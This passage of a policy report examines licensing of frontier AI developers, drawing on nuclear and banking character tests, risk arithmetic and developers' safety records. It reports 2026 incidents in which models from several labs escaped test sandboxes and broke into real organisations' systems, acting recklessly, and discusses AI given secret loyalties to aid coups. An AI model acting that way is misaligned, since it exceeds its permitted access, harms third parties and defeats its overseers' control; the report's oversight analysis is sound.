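MIRI assumes something close to the last column, but with a much higher number than 2%. Supporters of permitting a few developers have in mind something closer to the second column, where barring developers does real good. The truth is probably a mix of the two, because frontier developers use similar training methods but differ in their security and willingness to stop.

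The table treats all developers as equally careful. Suppose four have a 1% chance of disaster and the fifth has a 6% chance, so the average is still 2%. The combined risk is 9.7%. Barring the careless developer reduces it to 3.9%, while barring one of the careful ones reduces it only to 8.8%. This is the strongest case for selecting developers, but it holds only if the authority can tell which developers are careless.

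Risk also depends on how many models are trained. A monopoly that trained five successive models, each with an independent 2% chance of disaster, would bring the total risk back to 9.6%. Having more developers also means more attempts at solving alignment. If each had an independent 20% chance of finding a method that works, five would have a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. That would help only if the successful developer shared its method with competitors before one of them caused a disaster.

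### Barring nobody

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was the state of the art, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against barring anyone from building powerful AI. They point out that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law. A government could watch data centres for large training runs, but as training gets cheaper it would have to watch more and more people, which would take increasingly draconian surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. They think licensing would help for a few years at most, while concentrating the industry in a handful of firms.

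Their evidence on cost is strong, although the figures are now old. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, took 384 chips and 60 days, which they priced at under $1 million. That figure uses the lower of the rental rates they list, and the higher rate gives about $2.3 million, but many organisations could have afforded either sum.

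Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty for MIRI, accept much the same premise. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, which fits the prediction of "a few years" well. They conclude that governments must restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not begin imposing such restrictions. Which response is right depends mostly on how bad the feared disaster is, because few people would accept controls on research to prevent ordinary harms.

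A defender of licensing can reply that the frontier moves as costs fall. Anyone may eventually be able to afford to build a model as capable as GPT-4, but only a handful of firms can afford to build frontier systems. Those firms have investors, offices and large data centres, so they can't simply ignore the law. Licensing therefore works well against dangers that appear first at the frontier. It works less well against dangers that require only a fixed level of capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because a small developer will eventually be able to build a model that provides it. Licensing only delays dangers of this kind, and the value of the delay depends on whether governments use it to prepare, for instance by improving vaccines and fixing software vulnerabilities.

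Narayanan and Kapoor object to concentrating AI development in a few firms. If thousands of products use the same model, one security flaw exposes all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rejects once may be rejected everywhere. They also worry that a few licensed firms would influence public opinion through their chatbots, decide what people may say to those chatbots, and dismiss outside critics as uninformed. They would prefer a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits to build and examine the best models in the open, with guardrails for open-source AI.

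Some of this concentration exists without licences because frontier training is expensive. Licensing could still entrench it, especially if the conditions were costly to meet. The case for openness is weaker for the most dangerous models, since a developer cannot recall published weights to fix a flaw that outsiders find.

### Power in few hands

A small group of permitted developers might use its position to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove an old safeguard against coups, which is that they have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, who could refuse. If AI systems did these people's work, a leader might need hardly anyone's consent.

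Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AI systems that obey one person. An insider could give the systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the public but favour the insider at critical moments. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Permitting fewer developers makes exclusive access more likely. It also makes secret loyalties harder to discover, because fewer outsiders have the expertise to find them.

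The proposed remedies include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. The forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* adds that a government could restrain a developer that gets far ahead by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. Selling weights would keep rivals close, but each buyer would be another target for thieves, which works against one of the main reasons for having few developers.

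Scher and colleagues use the danger of concentrated power to defend a halt. They concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Concentrated power and loss of control over AI may also be linked. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI with that power, and would then find it hard to take back.

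Forethought's best guess in 2024, though it was very uncertain, was that a single Western project would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. It expected the choice between one project and several to matter less than the difference between good and bad versions of each. One of the better versions it described would keep several developers but require a central body to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. That seems the most promising compromise, since it would let the government stop a dangerous training run while leaving rivals with the skill and motive to expose one another.

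### A project run by several governments

Another way to limit the power of a single builder is to have several countries share control of that builder. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares an international project with regulated private firms. A monopoly would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, and government involvement might improve security. But a monopoly also risks slower innovation and abuse of concentrated power. The note tentatively favors the international project, though its main doubts are about this comparison.

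The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy or release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision, but would need other founders' support to pass one.

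Technical safeguards would back up the voting rules. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the consent of six of the nine. These safeguards could be weaker in practice, because half of the data centres would be on American soil and Forethought would split the weights only if that is technically feasible. The founding treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the founders should not fix the project's rules for good, because the first project to build AGI might end up as something like a world government.

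The proposal would also speed up AI development at first, by paying for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt. The author accepts this in exchange for a lead long enough to slow down later. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of alignment would think this a terrible trade, because the larger runs would come before anyone knew how to make them safe. The project would also still require selecting developers, since the governments would hire one or more companies. The suggested candidates are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

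## What would make a developer trustworthy enough?

A developer is trustworthy enough to exempt if it can keep the conditions of its licence, and will keep them even when that costs money and nobody is watching. Officials can examine ability fairly directly, but willingness is harder to judge because a developer that plans to break the conditions has good reason to act like one that doesn't.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

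Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think an authority that tried to avoid this problem by judging only models would miss much of the danger. They want the law to cover companies that spend heavily on frontier AI, whatever models those companies are training. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could be as light as publishing information or as heavy as the constant inspections at a nuclear plant. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these, so their argument supports examining developers but not necessarily licensing them.

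One of their reasons is that training compute is a weak proxy for ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks with more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier ability below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when running the model.

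Even counting the operations is contentious. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That is closer to what matters, but nobody can apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for them.

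The more important reason, at least for licensing, is that some dangers don't come from any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure of internal process can suddenly make a sound product risky. The comparison fits a company that runs its models on its own servers and keeps updating them, but it fits published weights less well because the developer can't recall or update them.

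The first of two main objections is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, a suspicious reorganisation would be obvious.

The second objection, that the rules would miss dangerous developers, is harder to answer. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as headcount. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), they thought training compute might be the most attractive option. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed that compute, combined with other measures, was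 preferable for the time being because it is clear, measurable and verifiable. Spending is a better test than headcount, since a company with 200 employees can still spend enormous sums on chips. But if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule based on spending will miss many of the developers whose models have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and admit they have no very good answer.

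A law can use one test to decide which companies it covers and another to decide what officials examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under supervision. That would suit a licensing regime, because officials can measure planned compute before training starts but have to predict the company's conduct. The threshold would need to be low enough to include models like o1-mini, or the law could add a spending test.

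### Six things to examine

Technical competence is probably the easiest quality to judge. The developer must be able to forecast roughly what its model will do, find dangerous abilities, and stop a training run that goes wrong. Its past evaluations are evidence, particularly if outsiders repeated them and got the same results. A practical exam would be better evidence. Officials could give the developer's staff an unfamiliar model with a hidden fault and see whether they find it. A review of documents is easier to game, because a company can pay consultants to write its safety plan, or hire respected researchers and then ignore them. Competence can also disappear within weeks if a rival hires away a small safety team.

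A developer must be willing to follow its safety plans as well as able to, as nuclear regulators learned about power companies in the 1970s. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1981), which licenses American reactors, describe a dispute over the Midland plant in Michigan. A licensing board had assumed that it needed only to check whether the company's quality plan was good on paper. In 1973 an appeal board ruled that, because managers have to carry out the plan, the first board should also have asked whether they were willing to.

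Security is easier to test than willingness, because officials can hire people to attack the developer and see whether they get in. Smith suggests that a licence require secure facilities and hardware, limits on who can access a model, and programmes against insider threats. Officials should also ask how the developer protects its algorithms, which an employee could carry out on a memory stick or remember. A developer could game the attack test by preparing one data centre for it and excluding contractors' laptops. A good result can also go out of date in a day if a team in a hurry copies the weights to a less secure cluster.

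Candour with regulators matters because much of the evidence about a developer's other qualities comes from the developer itself. The NRC staff say that inspectors can't watch all the work at a reactor, so they depend on the company for accurate information. Concealing a fact may therefore be more serious than the fact itself. The best evidence of candour is a history of reporting bad news before anyone asked for it. Officials can also compare the developer's reports with its internal logs and the accounts of former employees. A developer might try to evade these checks by burying one serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones, or by keeping its executives unaware of problems.

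American nuclear law reduces what a company can gain by deliberately staying ignorant. The U.S. Code's *License applications* section requires applicants for reactor licences to make their statements under oath. The NRC has also held that a statement can be false for licensing purposes even if the company didn't know it was false. AI licensing should copy both rules. They would make secrecy riskier, but they wouldn't make a company honest, and a new chief executive could still make an open company secretive with a single instruction.

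Governance is good enough if somebody inside the company can stop a profitable training run or release and keep their job afterwards. A charter that gives the board this power is weak evidence of this. Minutes showing that the board used the power against the chief executive's wishes would be much stronger, although a company could stage a veto over a product it didn't care about. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention requiring a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. That helps only while the board is independent, and OpenAI replaced most of its board within days in 2023.

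Employees may notice a governance failure before officials do. Bank staff and others already report problems to the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors. Of the 2025 reports that supervisors could classify, 63% concerned internal governance, according to Starling Insights' *ECB Publishes First Annual Whistleblowing Report* (2026). An AI licensing authority would want a similar channel that protects the people who use it.

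A developer's ownership and finances determine how much pressure its governance has to withstand. If Larkfield AI, the invented applicant, has enough cash for 18 months, it can afford to delay a model by six months after a bad test result. With three months' cash it probably can't, even if its directors think it should. Officials should look at accounts, loan agreements, voting rights and contracts, because a chip supplier may have more power over a developer than any shareholder. An owner who wanted to stay hidden could use a nominee, or hold an option to buy control after the licence is granted.

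A change of owner can disqualify an applicant, as happened with a reactor project in Maryland. According to World Nuclear News' *Ownership issues block Unistar licence*, UniStar was half American and half French when it applied in 2007. The French partner, EDF, bought the other half in 2010, which made the company ineligible because the law forbids foreign control of American reactors. Even after a nuclear licence is granted, nobody may transfer control of it without the NRC's written consent. An equivalent rule for AI would catch takeovers, but it might miss a flotation, in which a company first sells shares to the public, because the founders can keep control while the company gains thousands of shareholders who dislike delays. The licence should list a flotation separately as a reason for a new assessment, along with the departure of a chief executive or several directors.

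Past conduct is the evidence of trustworthiness that is hardest to fake quickly. The most useful examples are promises the developer kept when breaking them would have been profitable. But a developer can keep a clean record by promising very little, and a new company has no record. A record can also mislead after a change of leadership, because the people who earned it have left.

Officials shouldn't automatically exclude every developer with a bad record, because that would give companies less reason to improve and more reason to hide their mistakes. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treat past violations and false statements as factors to weigh, along with whatever the company did to correct them. The Virginia Electric and Power Company had made material false statements to the commission, but in 1977 a licensing board still found it fit to run its North Anna plant because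 its management had improved.

Setting a minimum standard for each of these six makes more sense than adding them up into a score. Excellent security doesn't compensate for a board that can't say no, and if a developer lies to its regulator, its good marks elsewhere may be worthless.

### How character tests work in nuclear power and banking

The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC ask about an applicant's technical and financial qualifications, citizenship and "character", a word that the section on applications doesn't define. The NRC staff wrote their 1981 memorandum to help define it, after inspectors found that Houston Lighting & Power, which was building the South Texas reactors, left too much to its contractor, Brown & Root, and didn't keep itself informed about the work. The staff proposed judging character by truthfulness, compliance with the rules, and whether managers had retained their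 responsibilities.

The staff knew that a vague test was dangerous. In a 1957 case about admitting lawyers to the bar, the Supreme Court had warned that "good moral character" could become "a dangerous instrument for arbitrary and discriminatory denial". The staff's answer was to require that every trait have a rational connection to the licensed activity, a principle they took from another bar case of that year. Under this principle, a regulator could ask an AI developer about hidden incidents, but not about its founder's politics.

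According to a later NRC decision, the licensing board found in the first phase of the hearings that Houston Lighting & Power had no lack of competence or character that would rule out a licence. A local group, Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power, objected that the board had counted a false statement against the company's character only if the company made it deliberately and knew it was false. The objection is fair, because a developer that is careless about the truth can mislead a regulator as badly as one that lies, and intent is very hard to prove.

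Refusals on grounds of character seem to be rare. In 1964 the NRC's predecessor upheld one against Hamlin Testing Laboratories for false statements and repeated violations, but the licence was for handling radioactive material, not running a reactor. According to an NRC appeal decision, a licensing board denied the Byron plant in Illinois an operating licence in 1984 because it doubted the plant's quality assurance. The board changed its mind after hearing more evidence.

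In 2013 the NRC's commissioners upheld the refusal of UniStar's licence because UniStar failed a fixed rule about ownership. According to Common Dreams (2013), which carried a press release from the project's opponents, this was the first time they had upheld the denial of a commercial reactor licence. The only earlier denial for a commercial nuclear facility, in 1997, was on grounds of environmental justice. Neither denial concerned honesty or management. A fixed rule about ownership is much easier to apply than a judgement about character.

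Banking supervisors apply a "fit and proper" test, mostly to individual directors and senior managers. The ECB uses five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, time available for the job, and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of skills. Large banks notified it of 1,672 such cases in 2025. It found some concern in about 41% of its assessments, but attached conditions, obligations or recommendations to only about 9% of its decisions. Banks withdrew 30 applications, equal to about 2% of the number notified, after the ECB signalled that it might refuse them.

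British figures show the same preference for withdrawal over refusal, so refusals alone make the test look like a formality. Between April 2007 and the end of 2012, the regulator refused 30 proposed appointments in finance, or one in 7,566, according to COVER's *Regulator approves 99.9% of workers since financial crisis*. Over the same period, firms withdrew more than 7,000 applications, many of them after close scrutiny. Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, formally refused no applications for new banks between 2020 and March 2025, but would-be retail banks withdrew 27 of their 52 applications from 2020 to 2024.

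Some of those applicants must have withdrawn for ordinary reasons, such as running out of money. When the regulator refuses an applicant, fitness isn't always the reason either. In one set of FCA decisions on new firms, seven applicants failed because they couldn't resolve the regulator's concerns. The deciding concern was the competence, capacity or fitness of senior managers in two of these cases, and the fitness of the firm itself in another two.

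The most useful features for AI licensing to borrow are the specific duties: to make statements under oath, to get consent for changes of control, and to name managers, whom the authority must approve. Licence conditions are also worth copying, because they let officials address a moderate concern without refusing a licence. An AI authority should publish withdrawals as well as refusals because, with so few applicants, withdrawals could make up most of its record.

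The tests don't transfer perfectly. A bank can replace a rejected director within months, but refusing a frontier developer could destroy a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so officials would be under great pressure to find it fit. The fit and proper test also applies mainly to individuals, and honest, able people can still make reckless decisions together when they are afraid of losing a race. After centuries of banking, it is easier to say what makes a good bank director than what makes someone fit to oversee a system more capable than any before it.

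### What a pass proves

Suppose 70% of applicants for an AI licence are trustworthy, and the assessment passes 90% of these and 20% of the rest. (The numbers are invented.) Out of 100 applicants, 63 trustworthy and 6 untrustworthy ones would pass, so the probability that a successful applicant is trustworthy would be 63/69, or about 91%.

A 91.3% chance that a successful applicant is trustworthy may be good enough for one licence. But with five successful applicants, the chance that all are trustworthy is 0.913^5, or about 63%, if the assessor's errors are independent. That leaves more than a one-in-three chance of having exempted at least one developer that didn't deserve it. The errors might not be independent, because the same trick could fool the assessor every time. In the extreme case, where either all five are trustworthy or none is, the chance that all are trustworthy rises to about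 91%, but there is a 9% chance that none is.

A stricter assessment that passed only 60% of trustworthy applicants and 5% of the others would raise the chance that all five are trustworthy to about 84%, but it would turn away 28 of the 70 trustworthy applicants. Under the original assessment, letting everyone who failed try once more, with an independent result, would lower that chance to about 48%.

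All of this assumes that the assessor knows the rates. In practice nobody does, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Applicants who are trustworthy | Trustworthy applicants who pass | Others who pass | All applicants who pass | Chance that one passed applicant is trustworthy | Chance that all five are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 20% | 69% | 91% | 63% |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 78% | 81% | 34% |
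| 40% | 90% | 20% | 48% | 75% | 24% |
| 40% | 90% | 55% | 69% | 52% | 4% |

The authority can directly observe only one of these figures, the overall pass rate, which is 69% in both the top and bottom rows. It could therefore pass 69% of applicants for years without knowing whether a licence was strong evidence that a developer was trustworthy or almost no evidence.

Financial regulators have a milder version of this problem. The FCA reports that 23% of applications under Britain's main financial services law ended in withdrawal or refusal, compared with 74% for one class of electronic money firm. The electronic money firms may have been worse applicants or faced a harder test. Rates also change over time. City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* reports that the FCA registered 13 cryptoasset firms in the year to April 2026, more than double the number in 2024, while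 rejections fell from as many as nine in 2025 to one. City AM takes this as a sign that the regulator is softening, but the fall in applications from 27 to 22 might suggest that weak firms had stopped applying.

A bank supervisor can learn from its mistakes because it assesses many people every year and can see which of them later cause trouble. An AI authority might license only five developers. If all five behaved well for a year, that would be encouraging but weak evidence. Even if each had an independent 45% chance of misbehaving visibly during the year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

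The authority could learn something about its error rate before it licensed anyone. It could pay skilled people, including former employees of AI companies, to prepare applications for fictitious developers with serious hidden faults, and mix these with practice applications from sound developers. If half of the faulty applicants passed, the 20% in the top row would be much too optimistic. The exercise would test how well officials read documents and conduct interviews, but not how well they predict a real company's behaviour years later.

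## How well have AI developers kept their safety promises?

The leading AI developers have kept many of their easier safety promises but have tended to weaken the harder ones. A licensing authority could consult two large scorecards, a disputed case under Californian law, and the developers' handling of a series of security incidents in 2026. Much of this evidence is about what developers publish, which can differ a good deal from what they do.

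### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the next year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, protect unreleased weights and report on safety. The government created no mechanism for checking whether they kept these promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

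The average score was about 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 got zero, including Meta, whose LLaMA weights had leaked in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on this commitment, each meeting two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% matches the company scores.

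OpenAI's 83% means that it had published adequate evidence on 25 of 30 points, some of them very vague. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero for security, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and press reports, so scandals could not lower a company's score. Some companies got full marks for watermarking because they don't make images or audio. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

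### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and depends more on judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public sources and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

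| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the Index) | 76.7% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 (D+) |
| IBM | 53.3% | Not graded |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% each | Not graded |
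| Cohere | 43.3% | Not graded |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% each | Not graded |
| Apple | 13.3% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic's grades ranged from B+ for sharing information to D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company scored above D+ in that area.

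The experts applied their own standards of good practice rather than checking what each company had promised, so Mistral could fail without breaking a promise. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed about the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an advocacy group that has publicly disputed OpenAI's account of its compliance with Californian law. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

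Both scorecards put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. This agreement is only modest evidence that the ranking is right, because both reward companies for publishing information. For example, ten of the Index's 37 indicators are about sharing information.

### How the promises changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In early 2026 it dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a change the Future of Life Institute wants it to reverse. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this promise is much weaker because only Anthropic can say what it believes.

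OpenAI weakened its safety framework in April 2025 by allowing itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

The Future of Life Institute says that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that this system of voluntary pledges began to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

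The companies' reasoning is respectable, and similar to the argument for binding every developer by law. But a company that never meant to pause would give the same explanation, so an authority can learn more from the timing. The promises required little of the companies while dangerous models were years away, and the companies revised them as those models got closer.

The licensing authority should treat an announced change to a safety promise as better than a secret breach, since the public at least knows about it. Under a licence, a developer should need the authority's consent to make such a change.

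### Compliance with California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, turned some voluntary promises into legal duties in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about their compliance. They may choose what the framework contains and change it later.

The first prominent accusation came within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have installed them before release.

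OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests suggested that this model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the wording didn't look ambiguous at all.

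The state's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the breach remains an allegation. Even by OpenAI's account, the company decided what its own rule meant just as it wanted to release a model that the stricter reading would have held back. A licensing authority should decide what such rules mean before a developer has a model to release.

The absence of an official finding is weak evidence that developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, points out that the law has no systematic means of verification and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may therefore know of problems that the public doesn't.

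Developers do not have to report some serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A state official told a hearing in August that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Before passing the law, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

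OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the Hugging Face incident it asked California to widen the law and require developers to monitor models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that the change might both prevent disasters and burden smaller rivals. Both could be true, so an authority shouldn't treat support for regulation as proof of good character.

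The laws in New York and Illinois also cover incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains, but the prominent public dispute so far concerns California.

### Who disclosed the 2026 test incidents

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case a contractor, Irregular, was running a test environment that should have had no internet connection. The three developers were at fault in similar ways but responded differently, so comparing their responses is unusually informative.

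Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, about three months after the earliest of these incidents.

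That account was incomplete and understated how badly the models had behaved. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In a second report, on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its suggestion that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It said that the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly, and that its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It published the most worrying transcript and gave METR wide access to records and staff.

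The Information, a news outlet, made Meta's incident public. Meta confirmed it on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not name the affected company, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

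Google was slower. Its model entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, shortly before or after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google's explanation was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified a company as real (quoted from the Journal in Willison, 2026). Google contacted the affected companies, but *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026) points out that Google named neither them nor the model.

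| Developer | When the incidents happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who made them public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | The Information |
| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

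Anthropic has the best disclosure record of the three, but it hasn't always been the first to report incidents or reported them fully. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident involving an Anthropic model during the institute's own tests. In October, Anthropic described further unwanted activity by its agents but didn't name the websites involved. The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, then reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

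OpenAI's record is mixed too. Hugging Face described the July attack five days before OpenAI acknowledged responsibility. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found more affected organisations than it had first said. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had earlier attacked RubyGems, a software repository.

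None of the developers noticed what its model was doing in time to prevent the intrusions. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that they had not been monitoring such tests in real time. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing and disclosure.

### Why honesty can look like carelessness

A simple count of incidents would favour Google, with three, over Anthropic, with four, even though Anthropic searched harder and said far more. Suppose two hypothetical developers have each had ten serious incidents. The first searches its records thoroughly, finds eight and publishes all of them. The second searches a little, finds two and publishes one. The first would look eight times as dangerous. If the licensing authority refused licences based on such counts, developers would learn to stop searching.

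The authority could get a better measure by starting with incidents that outsiders discover independently and counting how many the developer had already reported. It could also record how long each report took and whether the developer had to correct it. A correction shouldn't always count against a developer. Anthropic's September report made its models look worse than the July one had, which is some evidence that the company wasn't just managing its reputation.

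### Costly restraint

Developers have sometimes held back when doing so lost them money or delayed them. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had already built the model, so the restraint applied only to its release. The cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate, because the group included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which are valuable customers.

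OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra in August, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause is evidence of restraint, but it came less than a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, when OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful.

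In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. This is the clearest example of a developer choosing to build a system later. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued during it. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its rivals, six weeks would use up about half of it.

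The benefit to the public was probably much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But what the company gave up matters more for judging its character than the public benefit does, because a careless developer would be less willing to make that sacrifice.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead "at many points". Outsiders can see when a company withholds a product, but they can't easily tell whether the company would have been ready to train a model six weeks earlier. The delay would be stronger evidence if Anthropic showed an authority its original schedule and let the authority confirm when training began.

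### Would developers behave the same way under a licence?

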